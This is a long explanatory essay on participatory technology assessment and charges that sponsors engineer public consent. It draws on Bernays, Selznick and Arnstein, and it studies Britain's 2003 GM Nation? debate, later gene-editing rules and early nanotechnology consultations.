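# Sponsor influence and engineered consent in participatory technology assessment

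## What participatory technology assessment is and what its critics allege

Participatory technology assessment is organised discussion in which lay people or interested groups assess a technology to inform decisions about it. The technology may be a genetically modified (GM) crop, a nuclear power station or a genetic test. In the most common form, a small group of lay people called a citizen panel hears evidence, questions experts and writes a report. Consensus conferences and citizens' juries are types of citizen panel. The panel advises a parliament, ministry or company, which still makes the decision.

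The sponsor of a participatory technology assessment is the body that commissions or pays for it. Sponsors often have a stake in the result, and since the 1970s critics have charged that some use participation to win acceptance for decisions they have already made. Engineered consent is acceptance of this kind, which comes from the design of the process rather than from a free judgment that could have gone the other way.

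### Danish and British origins

Technology assessment began as work for experts. Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, traces it to 1960s debates that led the US Congress to set up the Office of Technology Assessment. Its purpose, according to the sociologist Pellizzoni, is to make policy more effective and more legitimate by helping policymakers know more about its consequences.

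Hennen's case for adding the public rests on an argument that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas made in the same decade. Politicians cannot choose the goals and leave scientists to find the means, because some goals turn out to be unworkable or too expensive once someone examines the means. Scientists cannot decide alone either, because facts about a technology do not determine which needs it ought to serve. In a democracy, an informed public must help weigh goals and means against each other. A panel is a small-scale version of that public. It should show what people would think of a technology after studying it, whereas opinion polls include the views of many who have never considered it.

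Denmark built the model that others copied. Levidow (2009), in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology?*, describes how a parliamentary majority in 1986 banned the release of genetically modified organisms unless the ecological consequences were sufficiently understood. Parliament also paid for a public information campaign and earmarked part of the money for environmental groups and trade unions. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advises Parliament, held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, while Parliament was debating the subject. Parliament followed a key recommendation by excluding animals from the national gene technology research programme for 1987 to 1990. More than 500 local meetings followed. Advocates of lay panels have cited this case ever since, but the panel alone is hard to credit because Parliament was already sceptical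 and critics of the technology had public funds and an audience.

Britain came to lay panels by a different route. In the 1980s and early 1990s its scientific institutions worked largely from the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it, so they responded to opposition with more explanation. Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014), in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?*, write that the campaigns of those years were based on an image of the public as both ignorant and hostile. Ministers had also told people for years that British beef was safe, but in March 1996 the government announced that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably passed to humans, in whom it was fatal. More explanation was unlikely to restore trust, because the people who had doubted the official explanations had been right to. In 2000 a House of Lords committee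 report, *Science and Society*, urged that dialogue with the public become a normal part of making science policy. Ministries and research funders began to commission such dialogue, most visibly in GM Nation?, the 2003 debate on GM crops.

The deficit model persisted even though the vocabulary changed. Stilgoe and colleagues, who have themselves promoted and run public dialogue, warn that institutions can use it to gain trust for an approach they have already chosen. Institutions that do this still assume the public lacks something, now trust, which the dialogue is meant to supply. Lars Klüver of the Danish Board of Technology similarly argued, in remarks that Levidow reports, that participation started as a way for citizens to challenge policy and has become another tool of government, attractive to officials who know they lack public confidence and want to manage conflict early.

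### Who pays, and how a panel runs

Governments pay for much of this work. According to Stilgoe and colleagues, the new money for dialogue, at least in Europe, has come largely from public sources attached to technologies that governments consider strategically important. Singh writes in *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* that decision makers commissioned the vast majority of citizens' juries in Britain, mainly to learn what the public thought. The German ministry that funded an assessment of herbicide-resistant crops in 1991 and 1992 was strongly promoting biotechnology. There are exceptions, such as the Nanojury, a 2005 citizens' jury on nanotechnology, which was the idea of a Greenpeace scientist and a Cambridge nanotechnologist. But sponsors usually have a stake in the result, because the bodies with a reason and a budget to ask about a technology are mostly the ones responsible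 for it.

A sponsor commissions a panel by naming a subject, setting a budget and finding an organiser, often a university centre or a specialist contractor. The organiser then recruits participants, which can be hard. *Replicating participatory devices* (Laurent, 2009) follows a forum on human enhancement that American universities ran at six sites in 2008 with a National Science Foundation grant. Newspaper advertisements drew too few people, and at one site an organiser walked the city handing out flyers. Recruits then receive briefing materials, such as documents, slides and videos, to inform their discussion. In the American forum these went through several drafts, and the organisers argued over how far the text should treat technology as developing on its own course.

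Panel members next meet with a facilitator, draft questions and put them to experts. In the Nanojury, each witness spoke to the 25 jurors for up to fifteen minutes and took requests for clarification. The witness then left while the jurors worked out their questions in groups, and returned to answer them. Singh says such exercises usually take twenty to fifty hours, spread over a few days or weeks. At the end the panel writes its recommendations, which are published, and the sponsor may or may not reply. The Department of Trade and Industry promised the Nanojury a response in September 2005. When Singh wrote his account, it had neither sent one nor explained the delay.

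At six points in this sequence the sponsor, or someone the sponsor appoints, makes a choice that could change the outcome:

1. Timing: when to convene the panel, and how much money, policy or law already binds the sponsor to a course by then.
2. Question: what the panel may discuss and which answers count as admissible.
3. Organisers and overseers: who recruits and moderates, and who sits on the steering board that supervises them.
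4. Briefing: what participants read and watch, and which experts they meet.
5. Reporting: who writes up the results, and which of them reach the public and the decision makers.
6. Response: what the sponsor promises to do with the recommendations, and what it does.

Somebody has to make these choices in any exercise, so a sponsor's making them does not prove manipulation. Andrew Stirling, a science policy scholar whom Hennen discusses, pointed out that a government can steer a committee of experts in much the same way, by choosing its members and the research questions that get priority. He warned that calling an exercise participatory does not protect it from such steering.

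### Where the charge comes from

The phrase "engineering of consent" comes from Edward Bernays, who helped found the public relations profession and favoured the practice. *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) sets out the profession's method, which is to study the public, settle on an objective, find the themes that will move people and then stage events that carry those themes into the news. Bernays thought this the essence of democracy, since it works by persuasion and leaves people free to refuse. He also thought it unavoidable, because the average American adult had six years of schooling and a leader often could not wait for everyone to understand.

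One of Bernays's techniques comes close to what critics of lay panels fear. He advised the engineer to begin by interviewing group leaders, from editors to the heads of barbers' and taxi drivers' unions. He observed that these interviews show what the leaders know, which appeals might work on them, and whether they will campaign for the cause themselves, so the engineer can question and recruit them in the same conversation. Unlike an advertising campaign, however, a citizen panel is presented as an inquiry, and critics of rigged panels object that people outside the panel will mistake persuasion for inquiry.

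Critics took their other term, co-optation, from the sociologist Philip Selznick. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) studies the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in the American South, and that stressed its closeness to local people. Selznick defined co-optation as absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability. He found two kinds. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives people a public role and a share of the responsibility but keeps the power, as the agency did with its local farmers' associations. In informal co-optation, the organisation makes a quiet bargain that gives real influence to a group strong enough to harm it. The agency did this with the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the farm lobby, who then shaped its farm and land policies in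 their favour.

A citizen panel resembles what Selznick called formal co-optation, because it is visible and its members speak for no organised group that could hurt the sponsor. His distinction between formal and informal co-optation is also a reason to examine the sponsor's dealings outside the panel. A ministry may consult twenty lay people in public while negotiating privately with an industry association, and those negotiations may be what changes the policy.

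Twenty years later Sherry Arnstein, in *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, turned the complaint into a scale. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and she ranked forms of participation by how much power citizens had over the result. She classed the two lowest of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation. In manipulation, officials put people on powerless committees for the purpose of "engineering their support". In therapy, they treat the participants as the problem. Her example is a Pennsylvania father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. When he complained to a community agency, its board invited him to child-care classes. She classed the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because citizens may hear and speak but others keep the right to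 decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give citizens a real share in the decision.

Most citizen panels fall on the consultation or placation rungs of Arnstein's ladder, and they rank low for that alone. One of Arnstein's own cases shows that this ranking can mislead. Officials in Denver only consulted poor residents about a programme, but it changed as a result. Planners had assumed that the residents needed lessons in shopping, because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents answered that the same storekeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to replace the lessons with new credit institutions.

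Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist of science at Cornell University, brought the argument to technology. According to Singh's summary, her 1975 article argued that much of what passed for participation was an attempt by the powerful to co-opt the public. *Savoir scientifique, politiques gouvernementales et démocratie* (Nelkin, 1986), a French translation of a 1979 review, compares European nuclear debates. It describes the "citizens' dialogue" that West Germany started in 1974, in which the government paid churches, unions and adult education bodies to hold discussions on the merits and faults of nuclear power. The nuclear industry carefully prepared much of the material. In France an information council could comment on government documents but had no mandate to produce its own expert studies or force the release of confidential papers. Nelkin concluded that both governments mainly wanted to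 convince people that nuclear power was necessary and safe. Sweden ran a more open programme, in which about 8,000 study groups took part and associations could use public money to hire their own specialists.

Nelkin's evidence about design is stronger than her evidence about purpose. The stated aim of the German programme was to support confidence in the democratic process, particularly over nuclear energy, and to rebuild it where it was missing. An official could have written that in the hope of quiet acceptance or in the hope that people would trust a process that could reject a technology. Nelkin and Pollak reviewed hearings, inquiries, advisory councils and study groups in the United States and Western Europe and judged that they had had rather limited success in reducing conflict, so if co-optation was the plan, it often failed.

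### Three charges under one name

Critics tend to run together three accusations that need different proof. They are easier to test under separate names: staging, tilt and futility.

Staging means that the sponsor set out to manufacture consent. Proving it requires evidence of purpose, such as a memo, a contractor's brief, a communications plan or an insider's testimony, showing that the sponsor wanted one answer and chose the design to get it. Arnstein had evidence of roughly this kind for urban renewal, where federal guidelines listed "public relations" and "support" among the functions of citizens' committees. A prior commitment, meaning money, policy or law that binds the sponsor before it asks the public, is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because a minister with a policy may still want to know what is wrong with it. A result the sponsor welcomes is even weaker evidence, because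 people sometimes agree with the government after hearing both sides.

Tilt means that the sponsor's control pushed the result in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. In Arnstein's example, survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children. The mothers had answered without knowing what else was on offer, and Arnstein suspected they would have ranked playgrounds lower if anyone had mentioned free prepaid health insurance. Organisers can also tilt a result out of professional pride. Hennen accepts that the pressure to deliver a presentable report may tempt them and their moderators to streamline a group's discussion.

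Showing tilt requires a comparison. The best evidence would come from similar panels that received different questions or briefings and reached different conclusions. Failing that, a critic can point to an option or an expert that the design left out and show from the participants' own reasoning that it would have mattered. A change of mind during the exercise does not by itself show tilt. Hennen objects that much of the critical literature treats participants' initial opinions as the authentic ones, when a person who learns something and drops a weak argument has done what the panel was for.

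The charge of futility is that the panel judged freely but nothing it concluded could have changed the decision. Proving it requires evidence from dates, contracts and legal powers of when the sponsor became bound, what it would have cost to withdraw, and whether the people who received the report had authority to act on it. It is not enough to show that the government did not follow the recommendations, as critics often do, because a government can read a report, weigh it and reject it. Hennen adds that independent expert advice also seldom has a visible effect on political decisions, so a lay panel without one may have fared no worse than advice usually does.

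Futility also differs from the other allegations because nobody engineers the panel's consent, and the panel may even say no. Futility harms participants who gave up their weekends believing that the decision was still open, and outsiders who accept the decision because they hear that citizens had a say.

A participatory exercise can be futile without being staged, as an invented case shows. In March a county council's transport department signs a ten-year contract for driverless buses, with a cancellation fee larger than the council's reserves. In September the council's participation office, which doesn't know about the contract, asks twenty residents whether the county should have driverless buses. It hires an independent facilitator and lets the residents pick half of the witnesses. After four Saturdays they vote fifteen to five against. The office publishes the report in full and sends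 it to the transport department, and in January the buses start running. Anyone who searched the participation office's files would find only people who wanted an honest answer, but they asked the question six months after the contract was signed.

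## A national debate that advised but did not decide: GM Nation?

The British government paid for the GM Nation? debate, which ran for six weeks in the summer of 2003. Ministers had to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially, and they promised to listen to the public first. Opponents of GM said the government had already made up its mind, while supporters said campaigners had packed the meetings. Both accusations are easier to test here than in most cases, because a team of academics watched the debate from the inside and most participants gave an answer the sponsor did not want.

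### A commission's advice and a minister's promise

In 1998 the government began farm-scale trials of GM crops engineered to survive a weedkiller, to test whether spraying them would leave less food for insects and birds than ordinary farming does. The UK Parliament's briefing for members, *GM crops in the UK* (2004), describes a voluntary agreement under which companies would grow no GM crops commercially until the trials were complete. Protesters attacked the trial fields, and police made several arrests.

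In 2000 ministers set up the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission to advise them on the social and political side of biotechnology. Its 20 members included the chairman of Greenpeace UK and a former research director of AstraZeneca. Its chairman, the lawyer Malcolm Grant, said in a talk published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2004) that the members were so suspicious of one another that the commission almost failed to function at first. In its 2001 report, *Crops on Trial*, the commission concluded that the trials should go on but could not settle the matter alone. It also called for a wider public debate, with meetings in the regions. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) quotes the commission's advice that policy should "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist".

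Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, accepted this in January 2002, according to Just Food's *Public debate on GM crops before commercialisation, says Beckett* (2002). In a letter that July she committed the government to a "genuine, balanced discussion, and also to listening to what people say". Under the terms of reference, which promised less, the organisers were to find out what questions the public had, supply evidence on them and let people reach their own judgments. They would then tell the government how the public's questions had shaped the debate, but the terms did not say how the debate would affect the government's decision.

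### Half a million pounds and six weeks

An independent steering board under Grant oversaw the debate. He appointed six members of the commission because they had found a way to work together, and added one person from each side: the director of the Five Year Freeze, which campaigned for a moratorium on GM crops, and the chairman of the Agricultural Biotechnology Council, an industry group. An official from the environment department also sat on the board. Lord Whitty, a minister, told the House of Lords that the official was there to account for public money (Hansard, 2003).

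The board's main contractor was the Central Office of Information (COI), the government's communications agency, which drew subcontractors from its lists of approved suppliers. A government body therefore did much of the daily work of consulting the public on government policy. Participants do not seem to have minded, since they later rated the people who ran the events highly for independence.

The debate was short of money from the start, with an initial budget of £250,000. In November 2002, Noisette's *Grande Bretagne* (2002) relayed a report in *The Observer* that the COI, the main contractor, put the real cost at £1 million and feared that an underfunded debate would lead the public to reject GM. If that is accurate, the COI had a preferred answer before the debate began, though a French newsletter's summary of a newspaper story is weak evidence. In February 2003 the department offered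 a further £200,000, according to GMWatch's *UK GM debate to include crop trials* (2003), and the budget ended up at £500,000. The industry was meanwhile planning a £250,000 publicity campaign, according to Rowell's *Debate, What Debate?*, an article written during the debate to urge opponents of GM to take part.

The timetable also slipped. Grant said ministers would double the budget if Scotland and Wales joined in, but politicians there did not want to be involved in a GM debate before their elections on 1 May, according to GMWatch's *Minister pledges redress for GM harm* (2003). The public phase ran from 3 June to 18 July.

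The public debate was one of three strands. In the second, a 26-member panel under the government's chief scientific adviser reviewed the research. The panel concluded in July 2003 that the GM crops and foods then available posed a very low risk to human health and that the crops were unlikely to invade the countryside. It could not predict how the weedkillers used with them would affect wildlife in the long run. In the third, the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit studied costs and benefits. It expected existing GM crops to bring British farmers little benefit, at least while shoppers and supermarkets refused to buy them, but thought later crops were more promising.

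Most participants debated without these findings, because both reviews came out near the end of the debate or after it. The results of the farm trials followed in October. According to Rowell, the commission had wanted the public to evaluate those results. Beckett, however, told the Commons in January 2003 that she feared critics would call the exercise a debate "about paving the way for decisions" if the trials became its main feature (Hansard, 2003). Her fear was reasonable, but as a result people discussed the crops before they could see the largest study of them. Ian Coates, who presented the economics review alongside Grant's talk, blamed poor planning. He said nobody had managed the three strands as a single project, so they were never likely to fit together.

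Around the launch, eight organisations, including Greenpeace, the National Trust and the trade union UNISON, wrote to Beckett to support the debate but complain about how it was organised. FoodNavigator's *UK government launches GM debate* (2003) reported that Sheila McKechnie of the Consumers' Association called it "a catalogue of errors from start to finish".

### Workshops, open meetings and closed groups

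The board wanted the public to set the questions, so it began in November 2002 with nine workshops around the country. Each had 16 to 20 participants and two moderators and lasted about three hours. Eight were made up of people with no active involvement in the subject, and one of people already engaged in it. Grant called the workshops a revelation. GM was much less on participants' minds than the Iraq war or Manchester United's results, and when the moderators pressed them, participants talked less about science than about who controls the technology and who makes the decisions. The board built the debate around these concerns and passed them to the science and economics reviews.

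The public phase had three tiers of open meeting. Six large, professionally facilitated events drew about 1,000 people in total. Local authorities and other large organisations hosted about 40 more meetings. The third tier consisted of an estimated 600 or more local meetings, which anyone could hold. Greenpeace, the National Farmers' Union, the Women's Institutes and scout groups all held them. Estimates of total attendance range from 8,000 to 20,000. The organisers never learned of many of the local meetings, and Rowe and colleagues point out that what people said at those could not have affected the final report.

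The board supplied the meetings with a toolkit of "stimulus material", which Grant admitted was "dull as ditchwater". Scientists had wanted it to contain statements of fact, others had insisted on statements of opinion, and board members from opposing camps had to agree on every part. The compromise removed the passion and made the toolkit unlikely to help either side persuade people.

A website with the same kind of material recorded over 24,000 visitors. People could answer a questionnaire of 13 standard questions about their attitudes to GM, either on the website or on paper. The board received 36,553 replies, split almost equally between online and paper, and these became pivotal to the final report.

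The board knew that people who choose to attend a discussion of GM crops differ from those who don't. To measure the difference, it recruited a control group of 77 people, chosen to reflect the make-up of the population, and divided them into ten closed groups that it called "narrow but deep". Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members researched the subject themselves, using the official material and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of what they read and whom they talked to. They answered the questionnaire at the start and again at the second meeting.

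### The board's findings

The steering board published its report in September 2003. Its summary, reproduced in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (2003), contains seven messages:

- People were generally uneasy about GM.
- The more they engaged with it, the harder their attitudes became.
- There was little support for growing the crops commercially soon.
- Mistrust of government and multinational companies was widespread.
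- People wanted more research, and information they could trust.
- They judged the case of developing countries separately.
- They were glad the debate had taken place.

Active participants were the most opposed to GM crops. According to The Independent, 54% of those who answered the questionnaire never wanted the crops grown in Britain, and 84% thought they would interfere unacceptably with nature. Almost all of those who did not rule out growing them wanted the government to meet at least one new condition first.

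The 77 were less certain than the active participants, who wanted a ban. They began with little knowledge and no settled view, and many wanted delay and further testing. After two weeks they were more willing to accept some benefits, chiefly in medicine and for developing countries, but also more worried about most of the risks. This runs against the deficit model, since they grew more wary as they learned more. The finding is suggestive at best, however, because participants chose their own reading, much of it second-hand reports from interested parties, and the change may reflect what they happened to read.

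The board found that many participants suspected that the government had already decided and that the debate was, in the board's word, "camouflage". They took part anyway, and the board reported that they had a real hope of influencing policy.

### What the evaluators measured

Rowe, Horlick-Jones and their colleagues had followed the commission for about 18 months when they offered to evaluate the debate. The board had no money to commission an evaluation, and Grant said later that he had seen no enthusiasm for one in government. The researchers carried out the evaluation without payment from the board, which gave them a good deal of independence but no contract they could use to insist on access.

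The evaluators judged the debate by three sets of criteria. One set was the sponsor's own. The board wrote down what would count as success only after the evaluators prompted it, when the first workshop had already taken place. Its nine objectives included some that could not be measured, such as running an "innovative" debate, and one that it was almost certain to meet, sending the government a report. The evaluators inferred another set from participants' answers to open questions about what had been good and bad. Many participants judged an event by whether they had learned anything.

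The third set came from the academic literature. In 2000 Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer had published nine criteria for a successful participation exercise:

- *Representativeness*: participants are a broadly representative sample of the affected public.
- *Independence*: the organisers run the process without bias.
- *Early involvement*: the public comes in as soon as value judgments become important.
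- *Influence*: the output has a genuine effect on policy.
- *Transparency*: outsiders can see what is happening and how decisions come about.
- *Resource accessibility*: participants have what they need to do their job.
- *Task definition*: the nature and scope of the task are clear.
- *Structured decision making*: the exercise has suitable ways of reaching decisions and displaying how it did so.
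- *Cost effectiveness*: the exercise is in some sense worth its cost.

The evaluators changed the eighth criterion to "structured dialogue", since participants in GM Nation? had no decision to make, and dropped the ninth because it was too unclear to apply. Rowe was on the evaluation team, so he was applying his own criteria. The participants' answers partly guard against bias from this, because people who had never seen the list complained about the same things.

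The team observed eight of the workshops, all six large meetings, several second-tier meetings and two of the ten closed groups. They gave participants questionnaires, interviewed board members, collected minutes and followed the press. The contractors kept them out of the workshop for people already active on GM, so they worked from a tape of it. They withheld their criticisms while the debate was running because their advice would have altered what they were evaluating.

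The evaluators found that participants enjoyed the large meetings and the workshops and mostly thought the organisers fair and competent. But they also found that participants were not representative of the public, that time and other resources were insufficient, and that the debate's eventual influence on policy was minor. The board had ten weeks to write its report, and the evaluators described the resulting analysis as "over-hasty, under-resourced and methodologically worrying". *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) attributed the flaws partly to time, budget and political pressure and partly to the organisers' lack of expertise in designing such exercises. In FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), Tom Horlick-Jones said that a debate of this kind needs a little more money, but that the organisers have to spend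 it well.

### Did campaigners capture the meetings?

Supporters of GM had good reason to complain about who came to the meetings. Observers counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour, according to a *New Scientist* report that GMWatch reproduced. Groups opposed to GM had urged their members to attend, and at one point the evaluators found that a pressure group's website had a better list of local meetings than the organisers did. People who attended the large events also complained about the imbalance, because they had come for a debate and found few supporters of GM to argue with.

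The evaluators could estimate how much this mattered because they commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI, using attitude questions from the debate's questionnaire. Interviewers visited 1,363 people at home between 19 July and 12 September 2003. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, 39% did neither, and the rest gave no view. Only 17% were strongly opposed, far below the 54% of questionnaire respondents who never wanted the crops grown, although the first question was about food and the second about growing crops. The evaluators concluded that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate had suggested.

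Still, opponents of GM outnumbered supporters in the survey by almost three to one. Some 42% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while 20% thought the reverse, and 85% said too little was known about long-term effects on health. But 56% thought GM could benefit developing countries, a view the 77 shared and most active participants rejected. Self-selection therefore made opinion in the debate more extreme and more certain than opinion in the country, but both leaned against GM. From a well-drawn sample, ministers would probably have learned that the public was wary, largely undecided and in no hurry.

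The survey also limits what can be concluded from the board's claim that attitudes harden as people engage. MORI had asked the same question earlier in the year, and opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February to 46% in late June, so it was falling while the debate was going on. The earlier polls were part of general surveys on the environment, which may account for some of the difference, but they show no sign that six weeks of meetings turned the country against GM.

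The closed groups were supposed to deal with self-selection but were too weak to do so. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected in *Nature* to the board's use of them as a control, and The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* describes the exchange. Even a perfectly random sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the recruiters had excluded people who knew a lot about GM or were involved in the dispute. In reply, the organisers put less weight on the groups as a measure of public opinion and more on how their members' views had changed.

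Anyone could attend an open meeting, and urging people to turn up is ordinary politics, so "capture" is too strong an accusation against the campaigners. The designers chose open meetings and an open questionnaire but then lacked the means to draw in people with weaker views.

MPs blamed the sponsor for that. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) called the exercise innovative and modestly successful in places, but overall "an opportunity missed". The debate had failed to reach beyond people who already held views about GM, and the information meant to underpin it had come too late. The committee held the government responsible for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight" deadline. If the committee was right, ministers helped to fill the meetings with their opponents by spending too little on the debate.

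Michael Meacher defended the debate's budget in February 2003 as environment minister. By November he was out of office and asking his successors whether the COI had mismanaged the debate and how the lack of funds had affected it. Elliot Morley replied for the department that the debate had been "a learning experience for all involved" (Hansard, 2003) and that the government would publish the lessons in due course. According to the Open University's account, the government disputed that £500,000 was too little.

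### Had ministers already decided?

People had several reasons to suspect the government's motives. Rowell reported that Tony Blair had told the Royal Society in 2002 that he could find no serious evidence of health risks in GM crops, and had praised the biotechnology industry's prospects. The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had held shares in biotechnology companies, which he put into a blind trust on taking office. GM firms had met ministers and officials 81 times in Labour's first two years. In Selznick's account, outsiders gain real influence through this sort of private access. Most awkwardly for the government, Meacher had said that public opinion had to be "managed". In the Green Liberal Democrats' *GM public debate was a fig leaf* (2003), Andrew George, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, later dismissed the debate as a cover for a government in too much of a rush to allow planting.

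Much of this shows only that ministers liked the technology. Blair's remark about health agrees with what the science panel found a year later. Grant, who had the most to lose by fronting a sham debate, said that ministers had written to him promising an open mind and had taken a very high risk by funding a board they did not control. When the report came out, Beckett also offered the board's independence as proof of the government's good faith, in FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*.

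Beckett announced the government's decision to the Commons on 9 March 2004 (Hansard, 2004). Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape from the trials commercially anywhere in the European Union if farmers managed them as the trials had. It would agree in principle to one GM maize, subject to limits on how farmers grew it and further monitoring by the company. She also proposed a code of practice to keep GM and other crops apart, and said the government would consult on compensation, funded by the GM industry, for farmers whose crops GM plants contaminated.

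John Whittingdale, for the Conservatives, quoted leaked minutes showing that a cabinet committee had settled the matter nearly a month earlier. According to the minutes, ministers were trying to "prepare the ground with key MPs" and the public was "unlikely to be receptive". He asked what the point of the debate had been when it showed that 90% of the public opposed GM crops. His figure was wrong, since the debate had measured the views of participants, not of the public as a whole. Beckett replied that the commission had never proposed a referendum on the trials, only an exploration of the range of public concerns. This was a fair reading of the commission's advice, though many people who attended probably hoped for more.

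MPs also objected to the timing of the approval. The Environmental Audit Committee had published a report on 5 March arguing that the trials were no basis for approving commercial growing, and the government approved it four days later. According to Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision*, the committee took this to mean that the government had not considered its objections in any depth.

The leaked minutes show a government preparing to win support for a decision it expected people to dislike, but they date from after the debate, so they cannot show that ministers had decided before it. The content of the decision is better evidence of whether they had. In the trials, growing GM beet and spring rape was worse for many groups of wildlife than growing the ordinary crops, while growing GM maize was better. The government refused the beet and rape and accepted the maize, so the cabinet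 was probably not determined to bring in GM crops whatever the evidence.

Yet the same match between trials and decision suggests that the public debate had little influence on which crops ministers approved. The 36,553 questionnaires came back hostile, and ministers still accepted the maize. Had the responses been enthusiastic, ministers would almost certainly still have rejected the beet and the rape, because the trials had gone against them. During the debate, Rowell had quoted Meacher as saying that the "key and sole criteria" were whether GM organisms harmed the environment or human health, which fairly describes how the government chose between the crops nine months later.

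European law also limited the debate's influence. Companies applied for approval with a scientific assessment of risks to health and the environment, and member states then voted jointly on the application. Britain could argue and vote, and it had some say through its own seed list and pesticide rules, but the approval procedure had no obvious place for a finding that the public was uneasy.

The available evidence does not support the charge that ministers staged the debate. Its hostile result does not clear them by itself, because a sponsor can try to manufacture consent and fail. But ministers let an opponent of GM onto the board and let the public's questions frame the discussion, and the board published findings that embarrassed them. They tightly controlled only the money and the deadline, which made the debate less likely to win anyone over. The debate was tilted against GM, partly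 because of the sponsor's tight budget.

Of the three charges, futility has the strongest support, at least on the question most participants thought they were answering. The government was not financially bound, as it would have been by a signed contract, and it could have turned down the maize. But there was no way for public unease to count against a crop that had passed its trial. Beckett told MPs that the debate showed a wish for caution, strong regulation and clear labelling, and that her policy met those criteria. The code of practice and the talk of compensation fit her account, but both followed separate advice from the commission, so they are weak evidence that the government listened to the public. The evaluators found no clear input from the debate in the policy that followed.

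Opponents of GM got much of what they wanted anyway. On 31 March 2004 Bayer CropScience abandoned the maize, saying that the government's constraints had made it "economically non viable", according to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*. The journalist John Maddox, writing in the same journal as Grant, thought the approval carried so many conditions that it was only a token. Public opinion may have had its effect outside the debate, through supermarkets that would not stock GM food and ministers who knew this.

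### British policy since

For years afterwards, governments largely left the subject alone. A second national dialogue, on GM food, was cancelled in 2010. In 2012 the Environmental Audit Committee went further than Beckett had and made public consent a condition. Its chair, Joan Walley, said ministers should not license GM crops "until there is clear public acceptance" (GMWatch, *MPs urge government caution on GM crops*).

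Gene editing reopened the question. The technique changes an organism's own DNA at chosen points and need not add genes from another species. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules covered it. Once Britain had left the EU, ministers could change those rules, and in January 2021 the environment department opened a ten-week consultation on doing so for England. People sent in written answers; there were no panels or national meetings. The consultation document stated at the outset the department's view that gene-edited organisms should be exempt from the GM rules if traditional breeding could have produced them.

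Most of those who replied disagreed. Among individuals, 88% wanted to keep gene-edited organisms under the GM rules, as did 64% of businesses, while universities and public bodies leaned the other way. These respondents had selected themselves, like the people who took part in 2003, so the 88% is weak evidence of what the population thought. The government announced in September 2021 that it would go ahead. It eased the rules for field trials in 2022, and the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 created a separate, lighter regime in England for plants and animals with changes that could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding. Regulations that took effect in November 2025 opened the market to such plants, with no requirement to label the food. Crops containing genes from unrelated species remain under the older rules.

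Ministers had evidence of a different public mood. When a parliamentary committee questioned the lack of labels, the department cited a 2022 YouGov survey of just over 2,000 adults, in which 57% found gene editing of food crops acceptable and 27% did not. According to GMWatch's *DEFRA caught hiding poll data to justify absence of labelling*, the committee could not check these results because the department had commissioned the survey "for internal use only" and had never published it. Other research sent to the committee suggested that consumers might be more sceptical.

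## Opening the debate after the investment: nanotechnology

When the British public debated GM crops in 2003, companies had already spent years developing them and the farm trials were almost over. A pamphlet published the next year by Demos, a London think tank, argued that this was too late. As *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) summarises the argument, people were protesting against both the crops and the assumptions that had led companies and governments to develop them, and a dialogue in 2003 could no longer change those assumptions.

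Nanotechnology offered a chance to start the debate sooner. It is the making and use of materials on a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, where familiar substances can behave differently. In the early 2000s governments expected it to create new industries, and some enthusiasts expected it to enhance human beings, but few products existed and most people had never heard of it. France, Australia and Britain consulted the public about it, and critics in each country accused the organisers of trying to win acceptance for plans already made.

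### How a commitment changes the answer

A late debate can end differently from an early one even if the sponsor is honest and the participants' values are the same. Suppose a city is considering building a laboratory for €200 million. The city expects €230 million in benefits, and residents value the risks at €50 million. Before construction, a panel that accepts these figures should say no, because the cost and the risks total €250 million. After construction, the €200 million is gone whatever the panel decides, so it should weigh only the €230 million of benefits against the €50 million of risks and say yes, even if it still thinks the laboratory should not have been built.

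In practice, the laboratory becomes harder to reject over time. It hires staff, firms move in nearby, and the politicians who backed it would have to admit a mistake if they closed it. Sensible participants therefore turn to matters on which their opinion might still count, such as safety tests, labels and liability for accidents. Their advice on those may be good, but it is misleading for the sponsor or a newspaper to report it as public consent to the laboratory.

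### Upstream engagement and its two purposes

The proposed remedy was upstream engagement, meaning public discussion before research and investment have fixed a technology's direction. In the summer of GM Nation?, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. They reported in 2004 that nanotechnology was still upstream in that its direction was unsettled, its social effects were uncertain, and the public had not made up its mind. They called for a broad debate about which directions were desirable and who should benefit from publicly funded research.

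Supporters of early public debate had different reasons for wanting it. The Demos pamphlet called for the public to help choose the direction of research. The Treasury's ten-year science strategy, also from 2004, promised early debate partly because technologies discussed late "may be held back by public scepticism". In its reply to the two academies, the government called public dialogue "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies". That aim rules out the conclusion that a line of research isn't worth having, which a government must be ready to hear if it wants the public's help in choosing.

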